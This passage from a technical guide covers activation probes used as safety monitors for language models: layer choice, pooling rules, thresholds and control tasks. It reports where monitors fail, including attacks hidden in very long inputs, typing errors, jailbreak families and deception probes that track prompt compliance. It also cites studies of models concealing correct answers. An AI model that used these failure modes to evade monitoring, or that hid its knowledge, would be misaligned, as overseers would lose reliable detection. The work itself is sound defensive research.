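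They also replaced the activation at the end-of-turn token with one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, but almost none up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on. The probe can still read the preference after layer 35, but by then the model has already passed the choice on to later tokens, so changing the end-of-turn activation has little effect. A researcher who wants to intervene therefore has to search for the best layer separately.

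### The layer-0 check

The probe's score at layer 0, the left end of the curve, is a simple test of the dataset. At that layer, the model has only looked up an embedding for each token and has not yet combined any words. If the probe scores nearly as well there as at the best later layer, the label can be predicted from individual words alone.

The check has to use the right tokens. Many probes read a token that is the same in every conversation, such as the one that ends the user's turn. Its embedding is then also the same in every conversation, so in most current models the AUROC at layer 0 is exactly 0.5, however obvious the wording is. The researcher should instead average the embeddings of all the tokens in the text, including the prompt. If token v occurs n_v times among n tokens and has embedding e_v, a linear probe on this average computes

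score = Σ_v (n_v / n)(w·e_v) + b.

This is a bag-of-words classifier that gives each token v the weight w·e_v. In older models such as BERT and GPT-2, the input vector also encodes the token's position, so the average can reveal the length of the text.

In grammar studies, probes are expected to score high in early layers. Li and Subramani's probes, for example, read the activation at a word, and the word alone usually determines both its dictionary form and its inflection. Across 25 models and six languages, linear probes identified the dictionary form best in layers 0 to 2, with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0. Their accuracy fell in deeper layers, from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly all depths. Small neural network probes lost less accuracy on the dictionary form than linear probes did, so part of that decline reflects a change in how the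 models encode the word.

A high score in the first few layers is more suspect when the probe targets truth or intent. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, truthfulness probes already reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 at one-eighth of the depth. Their sweep began at layer 4 in the two smaller models and layer 6 in the largest. These scores are surprisingly high for a property that should depend on factual knowledge. Some of TruthfulQA's answers may be identifiable as true or false from their wording alone, which a probe on averaged embeddings could test.

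The check only catches labels that can be predicted from individual words. If the clue is a phrase or word order, attention can assemble it within a few layers, and the curve will start low but rise steeply. Gilg and colleagues therefore used a stricter baseline, a probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which captures much of what a text means but not what Gemma prefers. The probes on Gemma's own activations predicted its preferences better than this baseline did.

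### Where published curves peak

The best layer varies with the property and the model, as the next table shows.

| Property | Model | Best layer | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form of a word | 25 models | 0 to 2 | Near 0% | Li and Subramani |
| True and false answers in chat format | Llama-3.3-70B | 20 of 80 | 25% | von Klinski and colleagues |
| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% | Sadeghi and Becker |
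| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA | Gemma-3-12B | 24 of 48 | 50% | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Preference between tasks | Gemma-3-27B | 32 of 62 | 52% | Gilg and colleagues |
| Correct answer that the model conceals | Gemma-2-9B | 24 of 43 | 56% | Dingeto |
| Whether the model can produce a correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 32 | 88% | Sadeghi and Becker |

Many of the peaks lie near the middle. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern more broadly in *Layer by Layer*, where they tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking search results. On average, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16%, depending on the model, and was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layers specialise in the training objective, such as predicting the next token, while the middle layers have discarded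 low-level noise but keep most of the useful information.

It is less clear how much the exact layer matters. When Gemma-2-9B was prompted to answer wrongly, Dingeto's probe still identified the correct option 85% of the time at layer 24. In the early and late layers, the probe's accuracy was close to its accuracy on questions the model couldn't answer. A researcher who probed only the last layer might have concluded that the model couldn't answer these questions either.

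Sadeghi and Becker found much flatter curves when they probed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could produce a correct answer. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC for any one property and model varied by at most 0.04. Only the early layers were clearly worse, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.915 at one-eighth of the depth.

The choice of classifier may explain part of the difference. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the mean difference for how activations vary within each class, and tuned the strength of this adjustment separately at each layer. It can filter out much of the unrelated information that accumulates in the late layers, but Dingeto used a plain mean difference without it. Some tasks in Skean and colleagues' study, such as clustering, compare embeddings directly without fitting any weights, so a poorly scaled last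 layer would reduce performance even more on those tasks.

The choice of token matters too. Dingeto probed the last token of each answer option. The model gives its answer at a later token, so the information may no longer be needed at the option once attention has moved it. Sadeghi and Becker probed the last token of the whole text. Nobody has varied the classifier and the token separately on the same data, so it isn't clear which matters more.

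Even when the AUROC curve is nearly flat, layers can differ in ways that matter for monitoring. Suppose scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of the positives, while one with an AUROC of 0.93 catches 41%. A team that needs a low false positive rate should plot each layer's true positive rate at that false positive rate instead of its AUROC.

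### Why a probe may fail at another layer

A probe trained at one layer may not work at another, even if both layers contain the property. Suppose that at layer 10 the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that later blocks move this information to the second coordinate and use the first for the topic. At layer 40, the old probe with weights (1, 0) ranks statements by topic, and its AUROC for truth is 0.5. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would still separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

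Gilg and colleagues found such a change in Gemma-3-27B. They compared the weights of their preference probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The late probes, from layers 29 to 59, had similarities of at least 0.5 with one another and at least 0.8 between neighbours. The early probes, from layers 2 to 17, were nearly at right angles to the late ones.

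They also applied each probe to the activations of every other layer. From about layer 26 on, a probe trained at one layer predicted preferences well at the others, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late halves of the model. This test is more informative than the cosine, because two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores. For example, probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet each partly predicted the other personas' preferences.

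Good transfer in such a test doesn't guarantee that the same threshold will work at another layer. Gilg and colleagues measured transfer with a correlation, which stays the same if every score doubles or rises by a constant. If activations grow between layers 30 and 40, a probe can rank texts just as well at layer 40 but flag far more of them. A probe moved to another layer therefore needs at least a new threshold, and training a new probe is usually just as easy.

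The direction also changes with depth for many other properties. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this change for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. It compared the mean-difference directions at the start and end of each concept's main region, the layers around a peak in class separation. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285. Re-estimating the direction at a single layer gave a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling noise explains little of the change. The start and end directions were still more similar than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.01.

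Henry proposed reading the probe just after this region, where the direction seemed to have settled. A probe from this later layer beat one from the peak in 341 of 493 comparisons. But against other layers at a similar depth, the proposed layers won only 263 times, which is no better than chance. The advantage therefore came from reading later in the model, and there is no good evidence that the settling point matters beyond its depth.

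### How the search for the best layer misleads

Von Klinski and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors shows how selecting a layer on data that resemble the training data can go wrong. For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data. For most probes the chosen layer was in the first half of the model, but for two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes, the procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama-3.3-70B.

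The training data probably explain these choices. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, attention can copy the difference between the instructions to later tokens within a few layers. For the probe built from answers to "Are you being deceptive?", the words "Yes" and "No" already differ in their embeddings. In both cases, a probe on an early layer could fit the validation data perfectly even if that layer represented nothing about deception.

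Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose new layers for these two probes, using a separate dataset in which characters lie or tell the truth. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Probe and layer | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
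| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

The early probes were weak almost everywhere, so the original validation scores were a poor basis for choosing a layer. Selecting the layer on the role-play data made the first probe much better with the original prompts. But the probe did slightly worse under shared prompts, and its AUROC on the compliance test fell from near chance to 0.170. The probe apparently tracks compliance with the prompt more strongly at layer 22 than at layer 4.

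Choosing the layer with the highest test score also inflates that score by chance. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.70 at every one of 80 layers. With 150 positive and 150 negative test examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 80 scores would on average be 2.4 standard errors too high, and the researcher would report about 0.77 instead of 0.70.

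The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers share most of their information and make similar errors. If the 80 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the highest AUROC would average about 0.74. With ten times as many examples, it would be only about 0.72 even if all 80 layers were independent. The problem is therefore most serious in small studies, which also have the fewest examples to spare for a separate test set.

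### Ways to avoid a misleading choice

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer before looking at any results. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 44% in advance and used their sweep only to check that choice. Averaged over the three properties, the AUROC at this depth was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. The layer that scored best on half of the held-out data beat the fixed layer by at most 0.006 on the other half, for any property and model.

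A fixed depth is riskier when the curve has a narrow peak, as in Dingeto's study, or when the property is most readable in early layers. Von Klinski and colleagues' ten final probes for Llama-3.3-70B came from layers 18 to 36 of 80, so the middle layer, 40, would have been deeper than all of them. However, their selection rule favours shallow layers because it picks the earliest layer when several tie for the highest score. The drop in score from using layer 40 instead is unknown.

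Nested cross-validation lets a researcher search for the best layer without the search inflating the reported score. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, uses four to choose the layer and fit the probe, and tests the probe on the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each part set aside in turn and averages the five test scores. The chosen layer can differ between rounds, and reporting these differences shows how stable the choice is. With 32 layers and five inner rounds of validation in each outer round, this takes about 800 probe fits, which is manageable because linear probes train quickly.

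In Dingeto's work, nested cross-validation changed the result of a test for knowledge left after unlearning, a procedure that tries to remove knowledge from a model. The original analysis found that a probe could still pick the right answer 39% of the time. The nested estimate was 30.0%, compared with 33.9% on questions the model had never been able to answer. It therefore gives no sign of remaining knowledge, although the original 39% might have suggested some.

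Dingeto also repeated the whole search with shuffled labels to see how well it could do by chance. For unlearned models, 8.6% of these searches produced a best score at least as high as the real one, so the result was not significant. For models that still had the knowledge but hid it, fewer than 0.1% did. Shuffling the labels at only the chosen layer would have ignored the search and made chance results look more convincing.

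Nested cross-validation can't detect a shortcut that is present in all five parts of the data. Selecting the layer on data from a different source can help, as it did for one of the deception probes with the original prompts. The selection data should differ from the training data as much as the data in the intended use will, and they must be separate from the final test data. The results on shared prompts and compliance show that this only partly solves the problem.

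### Combining layers

Another option is to use several layers and avoid choosing one. The simplest way is to train a probe at each layer, standardise the scores, and average them. If k probes are equally accurate and the noise in their scores has a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the variance of the noise by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Suppose five probes each have an AUROC of 0.85. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, as it might be for neighbouring layers, averaging the scores raises the AUROC only to about 0.86, compared with about 0.94 if the correlation is 0.3. It therefore makes sense to average probes from layers that are far apart, provided each probe works well by itself. Averaging the activations and fitting one probe is riskier, because the direction of the property changes with depth, so the signals from different layers can partly cancel.

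A probe can also read all the layers joined together, as He and colleagues' probes for harmful intent did. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to solve a task. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. The probe was a logistic regression on the last prompt token, trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250. The table compares its AUROC with that of single-layer probes.

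| Model | All layers joined | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Joining the middle and last layers beat the better of the two alone by 0.024 to 0.033 in every model. That is much larger than the 0.006 that Sadeghi and Becker could have gained by searching for the best layer. However, Sun and colleagues didn't report the best single layer, which may have been better than both the middle and the last.

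The penalty on large weights may also have favoured the joined probe. Suppose a useful coordinate appears identically at k layers and the probe needs a total weight of W on it. The penalty is W² for a single-layer probe but only W²/k for the joined probe, which can give each copy a weight of W/k. The same setting therefore constrains the joined probe less. Sun and colleagues describe one penalty as their default throughout, so it may have been too strong for the single-layer probes. Making it ten times stronger lowered even the joined probe's AUROC on Qwen3-1.7B from 0.894 to 0.879. A fair comparison would tune the penalty separately for each probe.

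The joined probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 663,552 weights, over 700 for every training example, so it depends heavily on its regularization penalty. With only 90 training examples, its AUROC was 0.826. Running the probe added less than 0.7 milliseconds per task. If it reads only one token per task, the activations for all 900 training tasks take about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Neither averaging nor joining protects against shortcuts, because both give the probe access to the early layers, where clues in the wording are often easy to read. If the layer-0 check shows that the words reveal the label, the researcher has to fix the data first, because the residual stream may carry the same clues into later layers even if the probe leaves out the early ones.

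For a first study on clean data, a single layer fixed in advance at 40% to 60% of the depth is a sensible choice, with the full curve as a check. If the curve has a narrow peak, nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation. For a monitor, joining the layers is also worth trying, because a gain of 0.03 in AUROC can let it detect many more positives at a low false positive rate.

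## Turning token scores into a decision about a text

A linear probe can score every token, but whoever runs a monitor has to decide about a whole prompt or conversation. This requires a pooling rule, which combines the token scores into one, and a threshold for that combined score. A poor choice of either can make a good probe useless. For example, when Kramár and colleagues averaged a probe's token scores, the probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long inputs.

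### One token or many

The simplest rule is to use the probe's score at a single token, usually the last one in the text or in the user's turn. Attention at that token can draw on everything before it, so its activation can summarise the text. This rule also requires storing only one activation per text. But the model may not gather information about the probed property at that token.

The alternative is to score every token and combine the scores. With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. This doesn't hold for the maximum, because the largest score comes from one token, while taking the largest value of each coordinate mixes values from several tokens into a vector that no token had. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used the coordinate-wise maximum, which worked best for detecting social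 and governance content in sentences, while the last token worked best for environmental content.

A probe should be trained with the same rule that will later turn its token scores into a decision. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token and kept the largest score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. They did not fit directions across all tokens, so the result is weak evidence about how maximum pooling performs when a probe is trained for it.

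### Four pooling rules

Let z₁ to zₙ be the token scores before the sigmoid. The text's score s is then one of the following.

- Mean: s = (1/n) Σ zⱼ
- Attention-weighted: s = Σ aⱼzⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(mⱼ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ) and mⱼ = q·xⱼ, with q a second set of learned weights
- Maximum: s = maxⱼ zⱼ
- Rolling window: s = the largest average of any M consecutive scores

Suppose text A is a harmless question with one alarming word, and its tokens score −2, −2, −2, 4, −2, −2, −2, −2. Text B contains a harmful request and scores −2, −2, 2, 3, 2, −2, −2, −2. Text C is text B followed by 92 more tokens, each scoring −2. The table uses a window of three tokens and sets mⱼ = zⱼ to keep the attention rule simple.

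| Rule | A (harmless) | B (harmful) | C (harmful, long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.25 | −0.38 | −1.87 |
| Attention-weighted | 3.90 | 2.49 | 1.32 |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rolling window | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The mean ranks B above A, the harmless question, but it ranks C below A because the extra tokens dilute the request. The maximum isn't affected by length, but it ranks A first because of one word. Attention weighting behaves like the maximum on short texts and like the mean on very long ones. Each filler token gets little weight, but with a million of them the weights add up and the score falls to about −2. Only the rolling window ranks both harmful texts above A, though it would fail if a harmless text contained three alarming words in a row.

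Long texts also cause more false alarms under any rule that takes the maximum token score, because every token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

A monitor that runs while the model is writing can use only the tokens written so far. Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling can still take little compute in this setting, since the probe only has to keep running totals of exp(mⱼ)zⱼ and exp(mⱼ) and divide the first by the second. Another option is an exponential moving average, eₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)eₜ₋₁, which gradually reduces the weight of old scores. At γ = 0.5, a token's influence halves with every new token, so the highest average is close to a plain maximum. At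 γ = 0.1, the influence takes between six and seven tokens to halve.

### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, all short except for 41 multi-turn conversations, and tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. One kind was long inputs, which they made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens.

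All but the simplest probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yⱼ. The MultiMax probe then has several heads, each with its own weights vₕ, and adds up their maxima:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Different heads can pick different tokens, and adding filler text does not dilute the result. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

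The next table gives error rates in percent. The rewritten attacks are attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms: short ordinary prompts | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: long attacks | Missed: jailbreaks | Missed: rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
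|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
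| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The errors on long inputs are the ones expected from the arithmetic above. Mean and attention pooling missed nearly all the long attacks, while MultiMax caught them but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts. Rolling attention avoided most errors of both kinds, although it was trained without long inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

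Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search produced variations on MultiMax. The best had a weighted error of 2.53, statistically indistinguishable from that of rolling attention, though the search had used some long inputs to rank its candidates.

Rolling attention still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and it did about as poorly as the plain attention probe on rewritten attacks. Prompted Flash and Pro had slightly lower weighted errors than any probe, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, plain attention pooling was among the best methods, so the more elaborate designs mainly help when inputs are much longer than the training texts.

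### Requiring several windows to agree

Technical conversations are hard for these probes because harmless experts use the same words as attackers. He and colleagues tried to make the probe rely on more than one word. Their probe averages scores over every run of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows:

s = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ over the K windows with the largest averages, where K = 8.

Training also penalises the probe when its window scores vary a lot within a harmless text, which discourages isolated spikes. When the finished probe runs, a moving average with γ = 0.1 smooths its scores.

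He and colleagues compared this probe with an earlier Anthropic design on biology conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier design uses the same windows but lets the highest-scoring ones dominate. AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but they report a 35.55% gain in the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. This probably means percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. The new pooling rule accounted for 13.5 of those 16.8 points, and the penalty accounted for the rest. Log-space AUROC improved less on chemistry, by 1.6 to 7.9 points, and by at most 1.1 points on general high-stakes conversations, which were about a tenth as long.

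The rule is less strict than it sounds because the windows overlap, so a single extreme token appears in 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself. If one token stands out and all the others score the same, K = 1 and K = 8 give the same result. The benefit may therefore come largely from training, where averaging eight windows makes the probe learn from more of each text. Averaging 16 windows worked less well than averaging eight.

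He and colleagues also tested a version of the rolling attention probe from the Gemini study. On Llama, it did nearly as well as their own probe on one biology test set, with a log-space AUROC of 93% against 96%. On the other set, a collection of harmful and harmless biology conversations, it reached 20% against 68%. Good performance on long code prompts evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of hard example. Their own probe also made mistakes, such as flagging questions about how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

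### Typing errors

Pooling also protects against small changes in the text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. These included errors such as a neighbouring letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark.

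Mistyping a token rotated its activation by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect on later tokens fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. A probe that reads the last token is therefore vulnerable to a typo just before it. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows the results when David and colleagues mistyped every second word.

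| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, so the weakness comes from where the probe reads, not from its linearity. Averaging over the whole text nearly removed the effect of a few local errors but did worst when errors were spread throughout the text. Attention and MultiMax can give the damaged tokens less influence. But few users mistype every second word, and in that condition the model's answers often changed too.

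A team can keep a last-token probe but change where it reads. David and colleagues appended a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens to the user's message, trained and read the probe at the end of the suffix, and discarded the suffix before the model replied. This reduced the loss from local errors from 12.0 points to 0.6, while training the original probe on mistyped prompts reduced it to 3.7.

### What AUROC leaves out

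In the typing study, the last-token probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. False positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so a probe that detected nothing in that range and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors come uncomfortably close to this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, none of which were test attacks, and set its thresholds using harmless prompts from real users.

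| Model | Average AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

These averages hide further gaps, including on one family of attacks, which wraps each request in a fixed template and adds a string of optimised characters. At the 5% threshold, the probe caught almost none of these attacks on three of the four models. A simple measure that uses no activations, only how improbable the text is, caught all of them on three models even at the 1% threshold.

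Sometimes the attacks score just below the threshold. On Llama-2, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples had an AUROC of 0.942 for the same family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Such a jump is visible in the ROC curve near the intended threshold but not in the AUROC.

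Selecting a probe by AUROC can therefore mean choosing the worse monitor. In an exploratory test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a probe specifically for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% rate it caught 81% of the positives instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Targeting 5% with the same approach, however, cut detection from 72% to 57%.

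### When harmful texts are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 text in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful texts while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million texts, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flagged texts that are harmful is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

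In general, if a fraction π of texts is harmful, this share is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the share to 8%. For half of the flagged texts to be harmful, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts hides this problem, because there the same monitor's flags would be right 99% of the time.

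A monitor like this shouldn't block users by itself, but it can use little compute to narrow a million texts to about 10,000 for closer review. If a second classifier keeps 90% of the harmful texts among them and clears 99% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful and 100 harmless texts remain, and the harmful share rises to 45%. This assumes that the second classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, which is optimistic. He and colleagues built a test set of harmless prompts containing words such as the names of toxins, and both their probes and a fine-tuned language model performed worse on it.

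### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling attention probe with a prompted Gemini model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe classifies a text as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. The larger Gemini model classifies the texts in between, so it can also catch attacks that score slightly too low for the probe to flag.

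The best cascade with Flash sent about 8% of cases to the larger model, although one passage in the paper's appendix gives about 3%. Its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone. Deferring more cases made the result worse because the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean deferring about 2% of cases if all prompts cost the same. The error bars are wide, and the researchers used test data to choose the best point on the curve, so the advantage over Flash may be smaller than it looks.

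### Setting and resetting the threshold

One way to set a threshold is to weight each kind of error and minimise the weighted total on validation data. Kramár and colleagues first weighted missed attacks at 1 and false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, but their probes missed too many attacks. Raising the weight on missed attacks to 5 cut the rolling attention probe's misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%, while false alarms on ordinary prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%.

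The other way is to choose a false positive rate, score a set of harmless texts and put the threshold at the matching percentile. For a rate of 1%, this is the score that 99% of the harmless texts fall below. The set has to be large enough. If a team uses the highest score among m harmless texts as its threshold, the true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m texts come from the lowest-scoring 95% of all harmless texts, which has a probability of 0.95^m. Gao calculates that the team needs at least 59 texts to push this probability below 5%. The same formula gives 299 texts for a false positive rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

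These texts must be independent, and each must be the unit in which the team counts false alarms. A monitor that checks each conversation ten times, with a 5% false positive rate per check, would flag 40% of harmless conversations if the checks were independent. The team can avoid this by setting the threshold on the highest score from each harmless conversation. Gao did this for an AI agent that attempted each task ten times. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 5% of cases.

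The harmless texts used to set the threshold must also resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues first set their linear probe's threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a dataset of carefully written instructions. On two datasets of real users' prompts, the false positive rate was between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and dataset. The probe's training data had included other Dolly prompts, which probably helped it give such prompts low scores. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to 5% or less, but the higher threshold also lowered the average detection rate by 20 to 36 points.

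A team can recalibrate a threshold on live traffic without labelling every text. If 1 text in 10,000 is harmful, the harmful texts barely affect a threshold that flags 1% of traffic, so the team can treat a random sample as harmless. This doesn't work for a threshold meant to flag 0.01%, because every text above it could then be harmful.

Resetting the threshold fully corrects for a shift that moves every score by the same amount, but it can't restore the ranking when some harmful texts have dropped below harmless ones. David and colleagues measured the 12-point loss from typing errors after resetting the threshold on the mistyped prompts, so to recover those points a team would have to change where the probe reads activations or how it is trained.

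## Choosing and fitting the classifier, with controls

Most of the probes described so far are linear, but a neural network trained on the same activations will often score higher. Around 2020, probing researchers disagreed about whether a higher score reveals more about the model or only about the classifier. This dispute matters a great deal for claims about what a model represents, but people who build monitors can largely ignore it, because a monitor only has to work on new data.

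### The case for each kind of probe

Simple probes can compute little on their own, so a high score from one suggests that the model has already put the information in a convenient form. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the text. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

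Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe. They reject the distinction between a model encoding a property and a probe merely learning the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations. Training also does not require a model to store grammar in a linear form.

One side values accuracy and the other simplicity, but Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pareto Probing* that pursuing either one alone leads to odd results. If only accuracy counts, a perfect probe measures the sentence rather than the model, by the data processing inequality. If only simplicity counts, a list that gives every word its own number almost always beats BERT, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity. They recommend training probes of many sizes and plotting accuracy against complexity. One of their measures of complexity is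 how well the probe can fit its training data when the labels are shuffled.

They also see the choice of tasks as part of the problem. Fixed word vectors did nearly as well as BERT at labelling parts of speech, but much worse when the probe had to recover the whole grammatical tree of a sentence.

A more complex probe may also do better simply because it uses more of the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option exam questions, which the model reasons through in writing before answering. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy and an attention probe 87.98%. Much of the gap may come from the choice of tokens, because the attention probe can draw on whichever ones reveal the answer.

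### Control tasks, step by step

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can memorise by itself. For part of speech, their method works as follows.

1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, using the real frequencies of the tags. "Love" might become an adverb.
2. Give each occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context, in both the training and test data.
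3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that never occurred in training. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo with 39,832 training sentences and 45 tags.

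| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

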